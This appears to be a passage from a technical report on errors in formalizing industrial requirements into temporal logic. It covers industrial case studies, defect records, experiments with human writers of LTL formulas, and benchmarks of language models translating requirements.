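Others have since extended the list. Abid, Dal Zilio and Le Botlan, in *Real-Time Specification Patterns and Tools*, proposed their own set for non-experts, and *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time* (2022) presents a unified catalogue of 58 patterns. The 2022 paper also explains that UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems, does not accept nested operators or operators with time bounds. Even an engineer who has the right formula for "halts within 200 milliseconds" therefore has to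 express the deadline some other way, for example with explicit clocks. This second translation, which untimed invariants do not need, is another chance to make a mistake.

### How well industrial requirements fit

In *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, Post, Menzel and Podelski took 289 requirements from five projects at Bosch, the car-parts maker. None had been written with model checking in mind. Removing headings, descriptions and duplicates left 245. A requirements engineer then tried to restate each one in Konrad and Cheng's grammar without changing its meaning.

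The engineer succeeded with 206 of the 245 requirements (84%), including statements that only define data, which the grammar covers indirectly. Of the other 39, 25 required something to be possible, such as starting the engine when the gear is in park. LTL cannot express this because the requirement concerns which futures are available, and an LTL formula is evaluated on one trace at a time. Post and colleagues added three patterns for possibility, but 14 requirements still did not fit. Five of these described what the product should look like, and one concerned other control units in the car. The remaining eight were too unclear for anyone to formalize, including one that required a "warning in central line of vision" without defining the line of vision.

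So the requirements that still did not fit the grammar failed because of their content or wording, and none failed because it set a deadline or an order of events. This weakly supports the view that wording matters more than the kind of requirement. The study checked only whether the grammar had a pattern for each requirement, and engineers can still regularly choose the wrong pattern when a suitable one exists. The patterns also do not cover every deadline. Konrad and Cheng's grammar cannot express an example from Post and colleagues, which requires the time between the first and last digits of a five-digit code to be under five seconds.

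The study also shows how much the 1999 survey missed by having no category for timed requirements. All five Bosch projects needed patterns beyond untimed logic, nearly always because of time bounds. The project in the earliest phase of development had hardly any of these patterns. Engineers may not know the deadlines at that stage, so the share of timed requirements in an archive depends partly on when it was collected.

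In *Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain*, Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas repeated the exercise at the truck maker Scania under harder conditions. They took 100 unfiltered requirements from four documents and worked from the sentences alone, asking the engineers only when they could not choose between patterns. About 70% of the requirements fitted a pattern, 24% described data or configuration, and 6% fitted no pattern. Excluding the data and configuration descriptions, 92% fitted. Filipovikj and colleagues attribute the failures to complexity, ambiguity and missing information. For instance, one requirement called for a signal filter, but the text did not include the equations that defined it.

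In a 2026 study at Volvo Group, *Controlled Natural Language Development and Evaluation for Automotive Requirements*, Kadiroglu and Abunaj found similar coverage with a different language. They designed a restricted English around the company's software requirements and tested it on 198 requirements that they had not used in the design. It covered 166 (84%). Another 24 were outside its intended scope and were identified as unsupported instead of being forced into a translation. The language's three layers deal with behaviour, workflow and storage, so the results cannot be sorted into the four kinds of requirement.

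The largest comparison outside the car industry comes from banking. In *Specification patterns from research to industry* (2012), Bianculli, Ghezzi and colleagues studied applications assembled from remote services. They compared specifications in research papers with those their partner, Credit Suisse, had written over a similar period. Slides for *Offline Trace Checking of Quantitative Properties of Service-Based Applications*, by Krstić, Bianculli and colleagues, give the totals as 290 academic and 625 industrial specifications. Bianculli and colleagues concluded that research, especially on specification languages, did not fully meet industry's needs.

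The slides also present SOLOIST, a language for the most significant patterns in such applications. It has operators that aggregate events within a time window. These could express a requirement such as "no more than three failed payments in any minute", which none of Konrad and Cheng's five timed patterns can state. A catalogue based on embedded systems can therefore lack patterns for timed requirements that matter to a bank.

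### The same sentence under different kinds

The share of requirements that fit each pattern varies widely between studies of fairly similar products. In the Scania study, 70 requirements fitted a pattern. Precedence was the most common with 25, followed by universality with 16, response with 11, precedence chains with 8, bounded invariance with 7, existence with 2 and bounded response with 1. In *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, Post and Hoenicke (2012) formalized 497 requirements from Bosch, in 16 sets, and used the precedence pattern once. About two thirds of their requirements were invariants, responses or bounded responses.

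Bosch had selected sets that contained timing requirements, which explains some of the difference. Trucks probably don't need precedence rules so much more often than cars, so the difference may also depend on who chose the patterns. The Scania researchers had never used the patterns before. At Bosch, the researchers reviewed every set with the responsible engineers and revised it until they agreed on the meaning. Filipovikj and colleagues suspect that the choice between precedence and response depends on how ambiguous the sentence is and how well the reader understands the system.

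One Bosch requirement appears in both Bosch studies in nearly the same words. If the locally measured voltage is not available, the system shall use the voltage value received from the bus (the car's internal data network). With shortened proposition names, the two studies contain three formulas for it:

1. G(unavailable → bus value used)
2. G((unavailable ∧ error active ∧ ¬bus off) → bus value stored)
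3. G((unavailable ∧ ¬bus off) → F bus value used)

An evaluator with little experience in the field wrote the first formula, and an experienced requirements engineer wrote the second. The engineer knew that the system needs the value only when an error appears, and that it cannot receive one while the bus is off. Both formulas are invariants, but they differ in which atomic propositions the condition contains. The third comes from Post and Hoenicke and is a response property, so it allows any delay before the system switches to the bus value. A benchmark that included this sentence would need one of the three formulas as its answer key, and that choice would determine whether the sentence counted as an invariant or a response.

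Post and Hoenicke found it generally difficult to distinguish invariants from bounded responses. In their example, a driver-assistance function has to be off when the system is in error mode. To a system designer, this is an invariant. In the software, however, one function computes the mode and another reads it shortly afterwards, so the assistance stays on briefly after the system enters error mode. A programmer would therefore write a bounded response, "off within 10 milliseconds". The English sentence is the same at both levels, and the deadline appears only in the formula.

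Under one requirement in the Scania study, the software shall use the replacement value "Not Set" when the parking-brake signal has the status "Error" or "Not Available". Filipovikj and colleagues say they could express this either as a response, where the replacement eventually comes, or as a universality property that applies after the fault. Neither seems right, because the response version lets the software use the faulty signal for an hour before replacing it, and the universality version requires "Not Set" forever, even after the sensor recovers. The most natural reading is a plain invariant that the replacement is in use whenever the signal is faulty. But the grammar they worked with had no pattern of the form "if P holds, then S holds as well", so one could only write "it is never the case that P and not S hold". Engineers at Bosch had found that wording unintuitive, and Post and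 Hoenicke added a new pattern at their request.

The printed formulas for the parking brake also wrongly use the same variable for the incoming status and the replacement value. The universality version therefore requires the variable to be both "Error" and "Not Set" in the same state, which is impossible, so the formula can hold only if the signal never fails. This mistake is in the propositions and would be just as damaging in any other kind of requirement.

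Scopes caused trouble at both Bosch and Scania. Bosch engineers could explain requirements in the restricted English right away, but Post and Hoenicke had to explain the scopes to them. At Scania, no scope captured the moment of entering a state, so it took a conversation with an engineer to turn a rule about a signal's initial value at start-up into an "after" rule.

### What defect reports record

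Error records would be more direct evidence than pattern counts if they sorted errors by kind of requirement. They rarely do.

Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, in *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, classified all 588 defects that engineers reported over four and a half years in the system requirements of one Bosch project, a voltage converter for hybrid cars. Reviewers of the requirements found 509 of the defects, and the other 79 were found later in development. In 359 cases (61%), the requirement was incorrect or incomplete. Among the defects found in review, the faulty part of the requirement was the wording in 85 cases, a parameter (a named value stored in a separate database) in 74 and the timing in only 8.

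These results don't show that timed requirements were easy, because the timing category covers only time values that were wrong or impossible, and other problems with deadlines were classified elsewhere. One requirement said that a voltage level had to be reached "before" a certain time had elapsed, when it should have said "at the latest when" it had elapsed. Langenfeld and colleagues list this error under wording, although it concerns whether the endpoint of a deadline counts. A wrong deadline stored in the database could likewise have counted as a parameter defect.

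The project had around 2,000 system requirements at the end, but the study also does not report how many of them set a time limit. Without that number, we can't tell whether eight defects is a high or low rate for such requirements.

Some of the mistakes that took longest to fix did not involve temporal structure. The reviews missed seven defects that were a wrong sign or comparison, such as < in place of >, and these took an average of eight working hours each to fix. Such a mistake sits inside an atomic proposition, so it can occur in an invariant as easily as in a response rule. Contradictions between requirements were rarer but took longer to fix, averaging 29 hours each among those the reviews missed. The worst took 86 hours and involved 16 requirements from different documents, all about error signals. Checking each of those 16 formulas against its own sentence might have found nothing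 wrong.

Older records from spaceflight have the same limitation. Robyn Lutz's 1993 study covers safety-related software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing two NASA spacecraft. A later summary, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), gives 87 such errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. An error counts as safety-related if it has "potentially significant or catastrophic effects". Such an error could break an invariant, miss a response or violate an order of events, so the category does not identify the kind of requirement involved. The errors were also in the software, and a program can violate even a correctly formalized requirement.

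### Defects that formalization exposed

Formalizing a requirement can also reveal defects that reviewers missed. It exposed the eight unclear requirements in the first Bosch study. At Scania, one requirement specified that two parameters determined the size of a fuel tank but not how they did so. The engineer had left out the relationship because it seemed trivial.

Post and Hoenicke also ran automatic checks on their 16 sets of requirements, all of which had already been through extensive reviews. They looked for outright contradictions, requirements that could hold only vacuously, and conflicts between time bounds. Time bounds conflict when the system can obey every requirement up to some moment but then cannot keep obeying them all.

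Two of the paper's examples, about infrared lamps in a car, show how such a conflict arises:

- If the test request is on, the lamps are on after at most 10 seconds.
- If the test request is on, the lamps stay off for at least 6 seconds.

Suppose the request comes on at second 4 and stays on until second 10. The first rule requires the lamps to be on by second 14, 10 seconds after the request starts. The second rule applies at every moment while the request is on, so it keeps the lamps off until second 16, 6 seconds after the request ends, and the two rules conflict. They would not conflict for a very short request, because the lamps could come on between 6 and 10 seconds after it. A reviewer who imagines only a brief press of a button will miss the problem.

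The checks found no outright contradictions in the 14 sets small enough to fit in the computer's memory, but 7 of them had conflicting time bounds. Reviewers had apparently caught the simple contradictions but missed the timing conflicts. Repairs took up to 10 rounds, and in one set of 10 requirements the researchers deleted two, changed five and added seven.

This is the strongest evidence in these records that timing is hard for people, but the difficulty it shows is in seeing how timed requirements interact. Each lamp formula may be faithful to its own sentence. Post and Hoenicke chose timed requirements partly because engineers tend to phrase them concretely, which makes them easier to formalize than others, but they also call them "notoriously hard to get right". They did not test either claim by comparing timed requirements with untimed ones. Formalizing a requirement took them two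 to three minutes on average, most of it spent understanding the English, and they do not report separate times for different kinds of requirements.

The vacuity check found one error, which did concern faithfulness. One requirement gave the accelerator pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", and the formalization excluded both endpoints. Another required the car to start recovering energy within one time unit if the pedal was at 0 and the driver was braking. Since the first formula did not allow the pedal to be at 0, the second could never apply. The mistake was an overly strong invariant, but the check found it because it made a timed response vacuous. Classifying the error by the requirement where it appeared would have wrongly counted it as a timed-response error.

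Like verification against a model, these checks mostly find formulas that are too strong, because formulas that are too weak rarely conflict with other requirements. If somebody formalized the first lamp rule as "the lamps eventually come on", omitting the deadline would remove the conflict, so the set would pass and the project's record could look better despite the error.

Human readers can miss such changes too. Kadiroglu and Abunaj asked engineers at Volvo to rate ten requirements alongside versions rewritten in restricted English. One rewrite scored well for readability, but the researchers later reviewed it and judged it unsafe because it contained an "or" that was not in the original.

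## Experiments with people who write and read formulas

Most formulas in archives have already been corrected. Experiments can record people's first attempts, and because the researchers choose the sentences, they can also count how many people got each task wrong. The most detailed experiments on LTL come from a group at Brown University. Their project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

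### Four rounds of questions about lights

*Little Tricky Logic* reports four rounds of tests that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues ran between 2020 and 2022. In the first round, 90 students on a logic course answered questions and wrote new ones for each other. Software then showed later students the questions that had caused the most disagreement. Experts tend to forget what confused them as beginners, so this was a way to find traps they would not have thought of.

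The researchers reused the most productive questions in three further rounds. The participants were 57 students in 2021, 29 researchers who had already worked with LTL, and 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. They wrote formulas for English sentences, described formulas in English, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. All the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light or, in the last round, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

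| Share of wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Describing a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The researchers' 28% is based on only 58 formulas, two from each of 29 people. Still, 22 of those people worked at least partly in formal methods, and the sentences were short.

People made about twice as many mistakes writing formulas as reading them, but the true gap may be smaller. The two tasks used different formulas, and an English answer can hide a misunderstanding. Someone who describes "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" has copied the operator's name without showing what they think U means. That was one reason for adding the questions about traces. Correct formulas can hide misunderstandings too. For example, a person who writes (x U y) ∧ F y probably thinks that U alone does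 not guarantee y, but the formula is equivalent to x U y, so it counts as correct.

### What people got wrong

Two of the researchers sorted the wrong answers into types. The most common type in writing was a missing "always", which they call Implicit G. For a sentence meaning "whenever red is on, blue is on then or later", the formula is G(red → F blue), and people wrote

red → F blue

This constrains only the first state. The label appears 64 times in the three rounds, on more than a third of the wrong formulas. It also covers adding an unnecessary "always", but people writing formulas more often left one out. Each of the five test sentences had at least one answer with this label. Removing an "always" from any of the five correct formulas makes it too weak, so a checker using the weakened formula gives no warning of this mistake, which is the most common one.

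Other people had the right condition at the wrong moment. They wrote "x and y" where they meant "x and then y", which needs x ∧ X y. One researcher translated "red is on in exactly one state" as

¬red U (red ∧ G ¬red)

Because G includes the present state, this requires red to be on and off at once, so no trace satisfies it. The correct formula has an X before the G. A tool can detect this mistake by checking whether the formula is satisfiable.

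For the same sentence, many people left the beginning of the trace unconstrained:

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This formula requires red to be on at some point and then stay off. It allows red to flash any number of times before that. Its writers seem to have expected F to pick out the first red state, but any state that fits satisfies F. Four of the researchers' formulas had this problem, as did those of 12 students in 2021 and 3 in 2022.

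The mistake about "until" was different because it appeared mostly when people read formulas. They treated U as its weak form, W, and so accepted "red U blue" on a trace where blue never comes on. On the trace questions, this happened 29 times among the 57 students of 2021, 9 times among the 11 students of 2022, and twice among the researchers. The label appears only twice in the written formulas, but the writing test was unlikely to reveal the mistake. The sentences that needed an "until" also required the second event to happen, so someone who believed U was weak would add an unnecessary F and still write a correct formula. The test had no precedence rules, such as "the press does not start before the guard is locked". Such a rule would have exposed the mistake, because that person would have written (¬start) U locked, which is too strong.

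Some people also believed that x must become false as soon as y becomes true. On that reading, (¬start) U locked would require the press to start the moment the guard locks.

People also made errors by adding extra operators. A common example was G(red) U ¬red, for a light that stays on until it goes off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but by their own definition of "until" it holds whenever red is off in the first state. It rules out the intended case, where the light is on first, because "G red" then requires the light to stay on forever.

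Some errors came from the notation. The 2021 students used Electrum, a language that writes X as "after", and several put "after" between two events, as in "red after not red". Electrum silently inserted an "and" at the space and accepted the formula. The developers of Alloy, the modelling tool involved, agreed to change this, and the 2022 students wrote X as "next_state".

Ambiguous English sentences also caused some of the errors. In 2021, 18 formulas were correct for another sensible reading of the sentence. For example, some students took "blue will turn on" to mean that blue must first be off. The researchers reworded the sentences, and only one such answer appeared in the next two rounds. The students in 2022 still got 47% of their formulas wrong. They were a small and different group, so the comparison is rough, but removing the known ambiguities did not make the task easy.

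### Finite traces and a symposium of specialists

In the 2024 follow-up, Greenman and colleagues tested five groups. Three of the groups had to answer for both infinite traces and finite ones (LTLf).

| Group | People | Judging traces | Describing formulas | Writing formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 2% wrong | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
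| Attendees of a symposium on LTLf | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same US course, after the lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Writing formulas was the hardest of these tasks for every group. The UK students answered 97% or 98% of the trace questions correctly but wrote a fifth or a quarter of their formulas incorrectly. Yes-or-no questions about traces are easier to guess, but guessing can't produce scores that high. These students knew what the operators meant and had trouble translating sentences into formulas.

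Surprisingly, the specialists did worse than the UK students, but several features of the test help explain why. The students had just had lectures on both logics. The specialists had 15 minutes during a conference, although some finished later, and nobody explained LTLf to them. Only eleven said they were knowledgeable about it. Each specialist received two of the five writing questions at random. Most questions asked for one formula per logic, so one misunderstanding could count as two mistakes. For example, the 24 formulas for "Red is on exactly once" that didn't constrain the beginning came from only 14 people.

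Finite traces added mistakes of their own. Asked to write "green is on in the final state" in ordinary LTL, six people answered F G green instead of saying that it was impossible, since an infinite trace has no final state. The reverse problem is more relevant to monitoring. The formula

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

makes the light blink forever once it comes on. One person described its finite version as requiring a trace of at least three states. In fact, no finite trace that contains a red state satisfies it, because each red state demands another one two steps later and the log has to end somewhere. A monitor that used this formula on recorded logs would reject every log in which the light ever came on.

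The US beginners had a further problem with "next". Eleven of their answers translated a ban on three red states in a row as

G ¬XXX red

They apparently thought that three X's cover three states, but XXX refers only to the state three steps ahead. The formula forbids red from the fourth state onwards and does not restrict the first three. It accepts a trace that begins with three red states and rejects one whose only red state comes later. This is the closest these tests come to timed requirements, which plain LTL has to express by counting X's. Someone with this misunderstanding could easily write a formula meaning "halts exactly 20 steps later" when the requirement was "halts within 20 steps".

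### What English leaves out

Gordon reviewed 40 mistakes from the last two rounds of the 2022 study. In 18 of the 24 linked to features of English, the writer confused a habit with a single occasion, almost every time by leaving out an "always". Three researchers also wrote "and" where English would imply "and then", and two students did the same with "if". Two other mistakes, both by researchers, fit a storytelling convention in which each clause moves the time forward.

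One of the storytelling mistakes concerned the blinking light:

F red → X(¬red ∧ X red)

In LTL, the right side of the formula is evaluated at the start of the trace, wherever the red state is. "Next" would mean the state after red comes on only if the formula described events in order, with "F red" moving the point of evaluation to that moment.

In nearly all of the 24 cases, people left out something that an English reader would have supplied without noticing. Leaving out "always" makes the formula too weak, while leaving out "then" can make it impossible to satisfy, as in the formula that requires red to be on and off at once. Mistakes with similar linguistic causes can therefore differ greatly in how easily an engineer finds them.

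The test sentences were unusually clean. Students had drafted three of the five, but the researchers had selected them and revised unclear wording. Working requirements are less so. Fischbach and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, surveyed 104 practitioners about 12 conditional sentences. They disagreed about whether the condition is merely sufficient or also necessary. Take "if the guard is open, the warning lamp is on". Some readers would formalize this as

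G(open → lamp)

and others as

G(open ↔ lamp)

where the double arrow also requires the lamp to be off when the guard is closed. The disagreement persisted even when the practitioners knew how the system behaved. It can affect a response rule just as easily as this invariant, because a reader may infer from "if someone hits the button, the press halts" that the press halts for no other reason.

### The test sentences by kind of requirement

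The "nearest kind" column below is this report's own grouping, because Greenman and colleagues did not sort their sentences by kind of requirement. The wrong formulas come from the two studies or follow directly from the mistakes they describe. In the formulas, r stands for red and b for blue.

| Sentence, shortened | A correct formula | Nearest kind | A typical wrong formula | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
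| Whenever red is on, it is off next and on again after that | G(r → (X ¬r ∧ XX r)) | Response with a fixed delay | r → (X ¬r ∧ XX r) | Too weak |
| Red is on in exactly one state | ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | Bounded existence | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | Too weak |
| Red is never on for three states in a row | G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ XX r) | Invariant over three states | G ¬XXX r | Both |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | G(r → F b) | Response | r → F b | Too weak |
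| Red is on for some time or not at all, then off for good | r U G ¬r | Order of two phases | G r U G ¬r | Too strong |

The formula in the last row is equivalent to "red is never on". The person who wrote it seems to have read it as "always red until always not red", which sounds right in English.

Gordon's counts allow a rough comparison of the sentences. Each one received about 23 answers from the researchers and the 2022 students together. Participants confused a habit with a single occasion three or four times in every row of the table, so a missing "always" does not depend on the kind of requirement. In total, Gordon linked seven mistakes to English for each of the sentences "exactly one state" and "then off for good", and three or four for each of the other three. Both of the harder sentences describe a sequence of stages, and their formulas put one temporal operator inside another.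 The plain response rule and the ban on three red states barely differed, with four and three mistakes linked to English.

The numbers are tiny, though, and they leave out 16 of the 40 mistakes because Gordon found no linguistic cause for them. The test used toy sentences about coloured lights, chosen because they had confused people. None of the five is an ordinary invariant about a single state or a precedence rule, and none has a deadline in seconds. The experiment therefore can't confirm that invariants are the easiest kind to formalize. Participants might have found "red and green are never on together" trivial, but the test didn't include it.

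### Judging a finished specification

If writing formulas is so error-prone, perhaps people could let a machine write them and check the result. How well that works may depend on the notation. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties*, Czepa and Zdun (2020) compared LTL with the specification patterns and with a language for processing streams of events, in two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total. Participants understood the patterns better than either alternative, which supports using templates, at least for reading.

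In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a task closer to what a safety engineer has to do. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which puts time intervals on the operators and can compare measured quantities. Their 62 participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to avoid the red players, take the flag and carry it home. The specification was valid if every plan that obeyed it would win the game for blue. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans in which blue lost.

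On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Since half the specifications were valid, a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that were too weak to prevent blue from losing. Siu and colleagues suspect this bias arose because people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also reanalysed the trace questions from the 2022 study by Greenman and colleagues and saw signs of the same bias. In one round, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones for traces that violated the formula.

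The format of a specification made no significant difference to how accurately participants judged it. They saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and they preferred the English. This seems to conflict with Czepa and Zdun's result, although the tasks were different. Judging whether every plan that obeys a rule is safe takes more than reading the rule correctly. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

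Knowledge of formal methods helped a little. The 13 participants who knew the field were very confident in their answers, and equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

In a follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. Two other groups first had to draw example runs that obeyed the specification, either three winning runs before answering "valid" or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also checked that each run obeyed the specification.

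| Group | Correct | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, so the extra 16 to 20 minutes produced no reliable improvement. The overall accuracy of 65% does not show progress over the earlier 45% either, because this test offered two answers instead of three. When the software did not check the runs, 34% of them violated the specification.

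On invalid specifications, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed the specification. That makes sense, since three winning runs are easy to find even if a losing one exists. One participant had a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". This person looked for a losing run that the specification allowed, which is the test for a formula that is too weak.

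Neither experiment can show whether people judge some kinds of requirement better than others, because each specification mixed rules about avoiding danger with rules about reaching a goal, and participants gave one verdict on the entire specification.

### Lessons, drills and examples

The evidence that training reduces mistakes is thin. The US beginners in the 2024 study wrote 66% of their formulas incorrectly before their lecture on LTL and 63% afterwards. The second test was harder, so they may have learned more than these figures suggest. In the 2022 study, researchers made fewer mistakes than students, but people who become researchers in formal methods may have been good at logic to begin with. Siu and colleagues also review older experiments with Z, another formal specification language. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did, and short courses helped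 people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the most systematic attempt at training, a free website called the LTL Tutor that is based on the catalogue of mistakes. Learners choose the right formula for a sentence or decide whether a trace satisfies a formula. The tutor creates wrong options by changing the correct formula to match mistakes people are known to make. For example, it turns G(e → F h) into e → F h, which leaves out the "always". A learner who picks that option sees a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. Someone who repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake gets an explanation of the underlying idea and more questions that test it.

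By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. The missing "always" was again the most common problem, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers. Finding the same pattern in a larger and more varied group makes it less likely that the Brown students were unusual. But the 23% error rate doesn't show that the tutor works. Choosing a formula from a list is easier than writing one, while the tutor picks questions about each person's weak points. Prasad and colleagues report no comparison of learners before and after using it.

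*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that lets people choose between candidate formulas without reading them. PICK looks for traces that some candidates accept and others reject. A person marks each trace as acceptable or not, and the tool drops a candidate after two votes against it. In the LTL experiment, the candidates were right and wrong answers that people had given in the earlier studies. The participants knew how to program but had essentially no knowledge of LTL, and they did as well as people trained in it.

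That comparison favours the novices, since the trained people had written their formulas from scratch and the novices just had to recognize the right behaviour. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues about the same work, reports that participants typically classified only 13 traces when there were nine candidates and 8 when there were three.

PICK's experiment with regular expressions, which are formulas for patterns in text, had a proper control group. People who chose directly from a list of four candidates were right 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the problem, while those who classified examples were right 58% to 84% of the time. On one problem, about calendar dates, all four candidates were wrong. Only 26% of the people who chose from the list rejected all four, compared with 66% to 70% of those who classified examples.

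## Benchmarks that give models untimed requirements

The people in these experiments mostly translated short sentences about coloured lights, but researchers have given language models longer and messier material, including requirements for real products. Newcomb and Ochoa let six models choose their own propositions. They took their 15 requirements from seven documents in PURE, a public collection of industrial and university specifications. Each model saw two worked examples and then translated every requirement in five separate sessions, so the six models produced 30 formulas per requirement.

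### Fifteen real requirements

GPT 5.2 had the highest pass@1 at 0.83, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.81), Claude Opus 4.5 (0.75), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.73), Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super (0.69) and GPT 5-mini (0.63). Pass@1 varied far more across requirements than across models.

| Nearest kind | Requirement | Rated difficulty | Pass@1 | Models right at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
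| Invariant | 2: simple global condition | Easy | 0.97 | 6 |
| Invariant | 5: global condition, several propositions | Medium | 0.90 | 6 |
| Invariant | 6: global rule with exceptions | Medium | 0.17 | 2 |
| Invariant | 8: permissions divided between roles | Hard | 0.27 | 3 |
| Response | 1: simple implication | Easy | 1.00 | 6 |
| Response | 4: implication with "next" or "eventually" | Medium | 0.63 | 6 |
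| Response | 14: checking messages and correcting errors | Very hard | 0.67 | 6 |
| Until | 3: simple "until" | Easy | 0.97 | 6 |
| Until | 10: retry until one of several conditions | Hard | 1.00 | 6 |
| Order of states | 9: sequential states | Hard | 0.63 | 6 |
| Unclear | 7: ambiguous requirement | Medium | 0.87 | 6 |
| Unclear | 11: ambiguous, difficult timing | Hard | 0.97 | 6 |
| Unclear | 12: many propositions | Hard | 0.87 | 6 |
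| Unclear | 13: several connected conditions | Very hard | 0.83 | 6 |
| Unclear | 15: difficult temporal reasoning | Very hard | 0.47 | 5 |

The "nearest kind" column is this report's own grouping, based on the short description Newcomb and Ochoa print for each requirement and on details in their discussion. Five of the descriptions fit more than one kind.

Grouped this way, invariants have the lowest average, 0.58, compared with 0.77 for responses and 0.98 for "until" requirements. If the difficulty came from reasoning about the order of events, we would expect the opposite ranking. But the invariant average combines two requirements that models nearly always got right with two, requirements 6 and 8, that they nearly always got wrong. Without those two, it would be 0.93.

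The two "until" requirements are not precedence rules either. In requirement 10, a system whose first attempt at a setup step has failed keeps trying until one of several stopping conditions occurs. Here "until" sets how long an activity continues, whereas a precedence rule such as "the press does not start before the guard is locked" bans an activity for a time. The high scores also give little evidence about whether models distinguish strong from weak "until", which people tend not to do. Newcomb and Ochoa judged triggers, scope, propositions and logical outcomes, and their checklist has no separate item for whether the stopping condition must eventually occur.

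Retrying helped with only some requirements. The six models got 11 of their 30 formulas for requirement 4 wrong, but each model wrote at least one correct formula in its five attempts. Four models failed all five times on requirement 6, and three did on requirement 8. Requirements 6 and 8 account for about 40% of all the wrong formulas in the study.

### A permission with an exception

Requirement 6 allows operators to override an automatic mode by hand, except during conditions called EMCON and HERO, which are military terms for periods when radio transmission is restricted. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula that, with longer names for its propositions, looks like this:

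G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override)

Here *auto* means that the automatic mode is active and *override* means that the system permits a manual override. The formula accepts a trace that consists of this state forever:

{auto, emcon, override}

The system violates the requirement by permitting an override during EMCON, but the formula is vacuously true because *emcon* makes its "if" part false. The formula specifies when the system must permit an override but not when it must refuse one.

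The X causes a second problem, which Newcomb and Ochoa do not discuss. Take the trace

{auto, override}; {auto, emcon}

The system permits overrides, EMCON begins, and the system stops permitting them. This is correct behaviour, but the formula rejects it, because the first state requires *override* to be true in the next one. So the formula is both too weak and too strong. A faithful version would be

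G(auto → (override ↔ (¬emcon ∧ ¬hero)))

where the double arrow covers both the permission and the ban.

Requirement 6 resembles the earlier rule that the press must not move with its guard open unless the service key is in, but its main clause grants a permission and its exception contains the ban. In the press rule, the main clause contains the ban and the exception relaxes it, so a translator who formalizes the main clause and moves the exception into the "if" part gets a reasonable formula. The same method loses all the safety content of requirement 6.

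Requirement 8 is also about permission. Only the user who started a call may talk, and the others can only listen. LTL has no operator for "may" and no variables for users, so the translator has to turn the permission into a ban and repeat it for each user:

G(talks₁ → started₁) ∧ G(talks₂ → started₂) ∧ …

Newcomb and Ochoa report that models often covered the speaker and left out the listeners, or the reverse. How serious this is depends on how the formula expressed the half it covered. If "can only listen" just means "must not talk", the formula above already covers the listeners, because "whoever talks started the call" and "whoever did not start the call does not talk" are logically equivalent. But a formula that only permits the first user to talk does not prohibit anyone from talking.

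The study's tally of mistakes also suggests that time was not the main difficulty. The most common mistakes were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), writing badly formed propositions (29) and using logic that accepts violations (23). Leaving out a temporal operator came fourth, with 18 cases. A wrong formula could contain more than one mistake.

Some of the judging was stricter than a test of faithfulness. Newcomb and Ochoa also counted it as an error when a model defined a proposition and didn't use it (12 cases) or phrased a proposition negatively (8), and neither changes which traces the formula accepts. In another place the judging looks lenient. All 30 formulas for requirement 1 counted as correct, and the paper prints one of them:

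(f ∨ ¬a) → X e

It has no G ("always") operator, so it constrains only the first state. Unless the requirement is about start-up, this omission is the mistake people made most often.

### Long sentences from two spacecraft

Nested logic is more common in aerospace documents. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems, one that turns the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun and one that controls thrusters and fuel. The sentences averaged 43.7 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15.3 in a set of academic benchmarks. About 63% had at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10% in the academic benchmarks.

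Given only a plain instruction to translate, GPT-4o produced 49 correct formulas (43.8%). It still found 98.5% of the atomic propositions, so its errors came mostly from combining them into formulas.

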